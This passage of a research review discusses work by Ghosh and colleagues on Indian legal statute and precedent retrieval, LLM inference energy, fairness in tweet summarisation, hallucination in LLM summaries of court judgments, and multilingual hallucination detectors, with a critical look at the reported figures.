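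Sharing results added 0.8 points for statutes and 1.8 for precedents, which is a small gain for the computation required. GPT-4.1 has to process the query again with each of ten precedents, for a total of about 109,000 words per query at average lengths. Training a single model on both tasks at once gave worse results for statutes than training separate models, and hardly helped with precedents. Training on one task and then the other worked better, and produced the combined scores in the table.

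The test is easier than a lawyer's search for two reasons. Each query is a full judgment, including reasoning that does not exist when a lawyer starts work on a case. The judgments are also public, so GPT-4.1's training data may include some of them with their citations intact.

Courts don't cite every relevant case, so six law students searched for relevant statutes and precedents for 60 of the queries. They found an average of 5.87 precedents per query, compared with 2.72 cited in the judgments. When Paul and colleagues added the students' choices to the answer key, GPT-4.1's lead over the best combined system shrank from 4.4 points to 0.6 on precedents but grew from 4.5 to 5.9 on statutes. The researchers conclude that citations are a good enough answer key for comparing systems. That seems right for statutes, but GPT-4.1's advantage on precedents largely depended on counting only the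 cited cases as correct.

*LLM-based Embedders for Prior Case Retrieval* (2025) tested newer neural models that use an LLM to represent text as numbers. The best model outperformed BM25, a word-matching method, on IL-TUR's precedent collection. That model's mean average precision, a measure that rewards ranking the right cases near the top, was 0.47, according to *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval Using Lexical, Semantic, and Rhetorical Role* (2026). The 2026 study's own combination of word matching, meaning and rhetorical roles scored only 0.32 on the same collection.

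### Questions from laypeople

The system that Ghosh described in 2020 would have to understand people who don't write the way courts do. Paul, Dogra and colleagues tested this in *ILSIC* (2026) on 8,127 questions from kaanoon.com, a forum where Indian lawyers answer the public. They removed questions that already named a law, then used GPT-3.5 to extract the laws in the lawyers' replies and treated these as the correct answers. The questions cover 567 or 569 statutes (the paper gives both numbers). These are the scores on the 836 test questions, in per cent.

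| System | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3.81 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3, instructions only | 7.04 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3, trained on forum questions | 10.91 | 31.52 |
| Gemma-3, instructions only | 6.94 | 21.50 |
| Gemma-3, trained on forum questions | 9.95 | 33.19 |
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 14.41 | 31.60 |
| GPT-4.1, with two solved examples | 14.83 | 34.23 |

At its best, GPT-4.1 found about a third of the laws in the lawyers' replies, and about a third of the laws it named were correct. After training, Gemma-3, a Google model small enough to run on one graphics processor, scored within about a point of GPT-4.1. The LLMs' macro-F1 scores were less than half their micro-F1 scores because the models did much worse on rare laws.

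Court records are far easier to collect than real questions, so the researchers checked whether the records could replace the questions in training. They used 399 statutes that appear in both sources and trained Llama-3 and Gemma-3 on either 5,793 forum questions or the facts from 12,930 judgments. They tested both models on 757 other forum questions.

| Training (micro-F1, %) | Llama-3 | Gemma-3 |
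|---|---|---|
| None | 20.74 | 25.59 |
| Forum questions | 32.39 | 34.76 |
| Court facts | 19.95 | 23.10 |
| Court facts in everyday language | 19.20 | 21.36 |
| Court facts, then forum questions | 32.88 | 34.67 |

Training on court facts left both models slightly worse than no training. (The precision and recall printed for Gemma-3 imply about 14%, not the printed 23.10%, but both figures are below its untrained score.) Having an LLM rewrite the facts in everyday language didn't help either. Paul and colleagues think the rewritten versions still didn't match how laypeople write. Another possibility is that forum lawyers and courts cite different laws for similar problems, which rewording the facts wouldn't fix.

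The answer key is a bigger problem here than in the earlier studies. A law graduate listed the relevant statutes for 50 of the questions and found an average of 5.46 per question, while the forum replies had 2.40. The combined lists averaged 6.53, so the two lists shared only about 1.3 statutes per question.

The models' ranking also reversed when the list changed, although the researchers describe the trends as consistent. On these 50 questions, trained Gemma-3 scored 32.88% against the forum replies, and GPT-4.1, given only instructions, scored 28.97%. Against the graduate's list, GPT-4.1 scored 22.71% and Gemma-3 scored 14.58%. Gemma-3 may have learned which laws the forum's lawyers usually mention, and how many. One expert and 50 questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

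GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the best scores in *IL-PCSR* and *ILSIC* probably understate what is now possible. A better model would still be scored down for naming a relevant law that the forum's lawyers had left out. A system for the public would also have to justify its answers. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), which presents a competing approach, criticises existing Indian legal models, including InLegalBERT, for not checking that reasoning can be traced to real precedents. That criticism is fair for an assistant that writes out its reasoning, which InLegalBERT doesn't do.

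### The energy used by language models

Ghosh's energy studies are about inference, the work a model does each time it answers, rather than training. In *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025), Poddar, Koley and colleagues, including two from Accenture Labs, measured the energy used for inference across many language tasks. Energy use correlated strongly with response time and answer length. The researchers could reduce it significantly by storing the model's numbers less precisely, processing a suitable number of requests together, and adding certain phrases to the prompt.

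Shorter answers are therefore an obvious way to save energy. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared prompts on open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi-3, Falcon and Vicuna. One of its measures, ROUGE-L precision, is the share of a response's words that also appear, in the same order, in a reference answer. With the default prompt, the averages for ten models ranged from 2.3% to 24%, so most of what they wrote was not in the reference. Asking for a minimal answer raised the average for all ten, and the larger Gemma model's rose from 21.3% to 55.9%. Cutting words tends to raise this measure automatically, so it can't show whether the short answers left out something useful.

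Speculative decoding can speed up a large language model without shortening its answers. A small model drafts the next few words, and the large model checks them together instead of producing them one by one. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) compared several versions of the method on programming, mathematics and news summaries. Energy savings rose roughly in line with the speed-up, and more steeply when the small model was much smaller than the large one. On the programming problems, two versions were barely faster than ordinary generation and used about as much energy.

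## Checking automatic summaries for fairness and accuracy

A summary leaves out most of its source, so what it keeps determines which views and facts readers see. Ghosh and his colleagues first studied whether summaries of tweets gave different groups of users a fair share of the space. Their later work on court judgments is mainly about accuracy, including hallucinations (statements that the source does not support).

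### Fair shares in summaries of tweets

The simplest way to summarise thousands of tweets is to pick out a few of them. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, tested eight standard programs that do this, using 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 2,120 about the 2016 US election and 488 about the MeToo movement. Each program chose 50 tweets from each set. The groups compared were men and women for Claritin and MeToo, and pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral tweets for the election.

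The groups' tweets were of similar quality, judging by their number of informative words and their overlap with summaries that people had made. Their opinions differed, however. Women criticised Claritin much more than men did, for example. The researchers considered three definitions of a fair summary:

- Equal representation means the same number of tweets from each group.
- Proportional representation means that each group has the same share of the summary as of the original tweets.
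- "No adverse impact" is a looser version of proportional representation. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its tweets that get into the summary, and it must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. US regulators use this rule to check hiring for discrimination.

As an invented example, suppose men wrote 60 tweets and women wrote 40, and a program picks ten.

| Men / women in summary | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Equal? | Proportional? | Passes 80% rule? |
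|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 3 | 11.7% | 7.5% | 64% | No | No | No |
| 6 / 4 | 10% | 10% | 100% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 / 5 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 67% | Yes | No | No |

No split satisfies all three definitions. The equal split fails the 80% rule because a man's tweet is much less likely to be chosen than a woman's. Only one split passes the rule in such a short summary, whereas a summary of 50 tweets chosen from 600 by men and 400 by women would pass with anywhere from 28 to 32 tweets by men.

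Eighteen of the 24 summaries in the experiment broke the 80% rule for at least one group. One program's summary of the MeToo tweets had 34 tweets by women and 16 by men, while another's had 20 by women and 30 by men. In five of the seven MeToo summaries that broke the rule, the under-represented group was women, who had written most of the tweets, although Dash and colleagues say that minority groups were under-represented in most cases.

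These results don't show that the programs favoured anyone, because picking 50 of the MeToo tweets at random would also break the 80% rule about 45% of the time. The researchers' more modest conclusion, that standard programs can't guarantee a fair summary, is sound.

Their own program, FairSumm, gives each group a quota and then looks for the set of tweets *S* with the highest score

*F*(*S*) = λ₁*L*(*S*) + λ₂*R*(*S*).

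*L* measures coverage by adding up how similar each chosen tweet is to every tweet in the collection. *R* rewards variety. To calculate it, the program groups similar tweets into clusters, adds up the values of the chosen tweets in each cluster, and sums the square roots of those totals. If every tweet has a value of 1, two chosen tweets score √2 (about 1.41) if they come from the same cluster and 2 if they come from different clusters. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between coverage and variety.

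FairSumm first adds the tweet that raises the score most, then gradually accepts smaller gains. It skips any tweet whose group has already filled its quota.

The quotas did not lower the summaries' scores on ROUGE, the usual measure, which counts the words a summary shares with summaries made by people. On the MeToo tweets, FairSumm scored 0.569 without quotas, 0.613 with equal quotas and 0.648 with proportional ones. The researchers suggest that people summarise opinions roughly in proportion without being told to.

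The method requires knowing each author's group. When the researchers gave 30% of the MeToo tweets the wrong gender label, summaries meant to include 25 tweets by women and 25 by men included, on average, 29 by women and 21 by men.

### What readers notice

Quotas are also based on the assumption that balancing the authors will balance the opinions. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked six people aged 18 to 30 to read 50 tweets about the election and 50 about MeToo. The readers then rated 15-tweet summaries that ranged from balanced to completely one-sided, without knowing who had written the tweets.

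For the election, most readers called the lopsided summaries very unfair and the balanced ones very fair. For MeToo, readers' ratings were unrelated to the numbers of men and women, and readers mostly based them on how well the summary covered different opinions. This is unsurprising, because readers can usually tell a tweet's politics from its text but often can't tell its author's gender. Gender balance could still matter, since readers wouldn't object to an imbalance they couldn't see.

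The researchers then built a measure of bias from the readers' own lists of opinions. The readers scored how well each summary represented each opinion, and the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which normally measures income inequality, to calculate how uneven the coverage was. This measure's correlation with the share of readers who called a summary very unfair was between 0.74 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. ROUGE's correlation with the share who called a summary very fair was only 0.51 to 0.64.

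The comparison favored the new measure, though, because the same six people supplied both the opinion scores and the fairness ratings. Part of the match may only reflect their consistency. Shandilya and colleagues also automated the measure by grouping keywords that occur together, and the automatic scores closely matched those from the readers' version.

### Building lawyers' advice into a program

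Picking tweets is a form of extractive summarisation, which copies sentences from the source, while abstractive summarisation generates new ones. An extractive summary can't add a name or an amount that isn't in the source, but a copied sentence can still mislead without its context.

Extractive programs often left out a judgment's final ruling, which takes up only about 3% of the sentences. Bhattacharya, Poddar and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Extractive Summarization of Legal Case Documents* with DELSumm, a program based on advice from two senior students and a teacher at IIT Kharagpur's law school. The judgment's sentences must already be labelled by rhetorical role. DELSumm must include the whole final ruling and legal issue, plus at least two sentences from every other part that has that many. It then fills the remaining space with the combination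 of sentences that scores highest within the word limit.

DELSumm first weights each sentence by its role: 128 for the final ruling, 64 for the issue, 32 for facts, 8 for statutes, precedents and reasons, and 2 for arguments. For facts, it divides the weight by the sentence's position in the judgment, because the lawyers preferred facts stated early. For reasons, it multiplies the weight by the position and counts only sentences that cite a law or an earlier case. The summary also gains 5 points for each statute it mentions, 3 for each legal term and 1 for each other noun phrase. Each term counts only once, to discourage repetition.

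The lawyers ranked facts above reasons, but the position rule seems to undo this part of their advice. If position means the sentence's number, as the paper defines it, a fact in sentence 10 scores 3.2 points and a reason in sentence 150 scores 1,200.

The test used 50 Supreme Court judgments, for which two law students wrote reference summaries. DELSumm scored 0.79 on the final ruling, compared with 0.58 for the best of eleven other methods, and 0.66 on the issue, compared with 0.39. On precedents and reasons, which make up more than half of the text, it scored 0.43, lower than the best method's 0.52. DELSumm had the highest scores for whole summaries, but its lead over the next-best methods was not always statistically significant.

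DELSumm needs no training examples, which helps when good legal summaries are scarce. The neural systems were trained on about 7,100 published summaries that the law experts considered too poor to use as references. But the advice and the reference summaries came from the same law school, so the test partly measures how well DELSumm follows that school's preferences.

### Language models as summarisers

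LLMs made abstractive summaries much easier to produce. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models*, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta's Llama 2, on 100 judgments from India's Supreme Court and 100 from the UK's. They compared these LLMs with two smaller models trained on American legal documents, Legal-Pegasus and Legal-LED, and with five extractive programs.

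All these LLMs are now out of date, so the results show what went wrong at the time but aren't a guide to current error rates. Several couldn't process a whole judgment at once, so the researchers had to split the text into pieces of about 1,000 words, summarise each one and join the summaries.

They used three measures of how consistent a summary is with the judgment, each scored from 0 to 1. The first, SummaC, uses another language model to estimate whether each sentence of the summary follows from the judgment. The other two measure what share of the summary's names and what share of its numbers appear in the judgment.

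When simply asked for a summary of a certain length, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.942 for names and 0.978 for numbers on the Indian judgments, meaning that about 6% of the names and 2% of the numbers in its summaries did not appear in the source. Legal-LED had a better SummaC score than GPT-4 Turbo (0.656 against 0.596), even though 28% of its names and 18% of its numbers did not appear in the source, so SummaC alone is a poor guide. None of the measures reliably detects a name from the source attached to someone else's actions.

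Some of the errors were serious. In a UK case, text-davinci-003 gave an amount of £4.5 million, probably because it mixed up the $2.5 million and the "Clause 4.5" mentioned in the judgment. In another, it described one of two Moroccan women as Tunisian. Legal-LED assigned an Indian case to the "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana", a city in Punjab. Deroy and colleagues found errors in almost all the summaries they checked by hand, although they focused on sentences that had scored badly.

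They tried three remedies:

- They trained Legal-LED further on 7,030 Indian judgments with summaries. Its score for names rose from 0.719 to 0.827 and for numbers from 0.819 to 0.976, and the researchers saw no more American courts.
- They told the LLMs not to hallucinate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score for names rose from 0.901 to 0.917, but its summaries contained fewer names and overlapped less with the reference summaries.
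- They replaced each name or number that was missing from the judgment with the most similar one that was there. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score for names rose to 0.929.

The third remedy was almost certain to bring an improvement, because every replacement came from the judgment. Replacement can also turn an obvious mistake into a believable one. In one of the paper's examples, it corrected the judge's name but left the date as 1 February 2020, although the case was decided decades earlier.

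Three senior law students rated summaries of 25 judgments from each country on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced them. These are the averages for India.

| System | Informativeness | Factuality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version for long texts | 2.98 | 4.20 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, text in pieces | 3.34 | 3.46 | 3.26 |
| text-davinci-003, text in pieces | 3.46 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
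| Legal-LED, trained on Indian judgments | 3.61 | 3.85 | 3.61 |
| CaseSummarizer (extractive) | 3.54 | 3.64 | 3.52 |

The long-text version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most accurate and the least informative, and it had the same strengths and weakness on the UK judgments. The students rated GPT-4 Turbo only on US government reports, and the result was similar.

CaseSummarizer's factuality score of 3.64 is oddly low for a system that copies all its sentences from the judgment. The students may have marked it down for misleading extracts, or understood factuality differently from one another. They agreed less on factuality than on any other quality, so these ratings are weak evidence about hallucination.

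According to the paper, LLMs and other abstractive models generally did better than extractive ones. The Indian results don't fully support this. The extractive model CaseSummarizer scored 0.238 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, while the best LLM scored 0.195.

### Detecting false answers in several languages

Software that flags likely hallucinations could reduce the work of checking, but most research on LLMs is in English. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used four open models, two from Mistral and two from Meta's Llama family, and counted any answer that didn't match the reference as a hallucination.

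One detector is a small neural network that takes in the model's internal activity as it begins to answer. The other two have the model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

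The table shows approximate averages for the four models, calculated from the paper's percentage changes. The detector is the one that reads internal activity, and it was trained separately in each language.

| Test | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals, correct answers | 77% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Naming capitals, detector's AUROC | 79 | 71 | 74 | 70 |
| Humanities questions, correct answers | 66% | 46% | 42% | Not tested |
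| Humanities questions, detector's AUROC | 79 | 66 | 62 | Not tested |

Datta and colleagues conclude that a shortage of training text affects detectors much less than it affects the models. That is true for simple facts such as capitals, but doubtful for the humanities questions. Those had four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right. From English to Bengali, the models' lead over guessing shrank from 41 points to 17 and the detector's from 29 to 12, a loss of nearly 60% in both cases.

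The detector also needs training examples in the language it checks. When the researchers trained a version only on English, its average AUROC on capitals was 80 in English but only 52 to 56 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, little better than guessing. Training it on all five languages recovered most of the loss.

Detectors based on a model's internal activity worked best, but outsiders can't use them on closed models. The study also didn't test summaries, where a model can misreport correct information from its input.

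### Human checking and its cost

Deroy, Ghosh and a third co-author conclude that LLMs are not ready to summarise judgments without supervision, and suggest that a legal expert should monitor the results. This states Ghosh's position fairly clearly.

Checking a summary thoroughly takes a long time. An expert can quickly search a judgment for a suspicious name or amount, but has to read the whole text to notice that the summary omits an argument. The UK judgments in the study averaged 14,476 words, which take about an hour to read at 240 words a minute. After reading a judgment, the expert could probably write the summary without much more effort.

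India's courts also had a backlog of more than 50 million cases in September 2025, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *India AI Justice Atlas*. If every summary needs an expert, many judgments may never have a summary. Summaries by people aren't perfect either. The law experts had a low opinion of the published ones, and the study did not measure how often people make factual errors.

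How much checking a summary needs depends on its use. A lawyer who uses summaries to choose which judgments to read will discover many mistakes when reading the judgments, so automation makes sense there. A judge who relies on a summary instead of the full judgment could decide a case wrongly, so the argument for an expert check is much stronger. The paper's recommendation does not distinguish between these uses.

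A checking rule would also be hard to enforce at present. AI has entered Indian courts largely through informal routes, including unauthorised use by judicial officers and staff, according to UNDP's *Ahead of India AI Impact Summit, experts discuss safeguards for AI*, which reports on a study by UNDP and two partners. *AI for Justice* (2026), by one of those partners, the Indian research group DAKSH, lists bias and hallucination among the threats to courts' legitimacy. The Delhi High Court has already ruled in a trademark case that courts can't decide questions of fact or law on the basis of chatbot answers.

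Research on these problems is growing quickly. Ghosh (2025) announced that the special issue on LLMs he co-edited for *Artificial Intelligence and Law* received 55 submissions, a record for the journal's special issues, and accepted 15. In October 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Systems and their Regulation", but it is not clear from the title which rules he favours. He does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI.
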